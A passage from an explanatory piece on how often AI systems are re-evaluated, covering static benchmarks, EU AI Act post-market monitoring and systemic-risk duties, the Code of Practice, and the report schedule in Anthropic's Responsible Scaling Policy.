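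The objection is stronger when the purpose is to compare research methods. Someone comparing a new training technique with one from five years ago needs to test both on the same items. It doesn't matter much if those items no longer resemble what people ask, as long as the technique's advantage isn't specific to old data. A static benchmark is usually the right choice for this purpose, and it costs less.

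### Legal duties and developers' commitments

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to keep checking high-risk AI systems, including some that assess whether people are creditworthy, after they go on sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the official text as amended in July 2026, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organisations that use the system.

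Article 72 sets no interval for testing. It requires monitoring that follows a written plan and is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have to judge for themselves how much monitoring is enough. A provider could comply by analysing complaints and outcomes without collecting a new round of test items.

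The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Some of these models have "systemic risk", meaning they are the most capable ones and their failures could affect society as a whole. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires their providers to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Providers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply, but they can also show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

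The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) combines trigger points with a yearly deadline. According to the law firm Kennedys, providers carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They also reassess their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage risks, at least every 12 months after the model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. The yearly deadline applies to the framework, so it does not commit providers to repeating every test each year. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, notes that providers must complete a full risk assessment before they release the model and monitor it afterwards.

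Some developers have also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it will publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

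This schedule combines fixed dates with a trigger for new models, but the dates apply to the reports, not the evaluations. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy's rules for the reports set no maximum age for those results, so Anthropic could publish on time using tests from a model's release. The policy also concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, so it wouldn't require a new test if Claude became worse at ordinary work. About once a year, an outside organisation will review whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.
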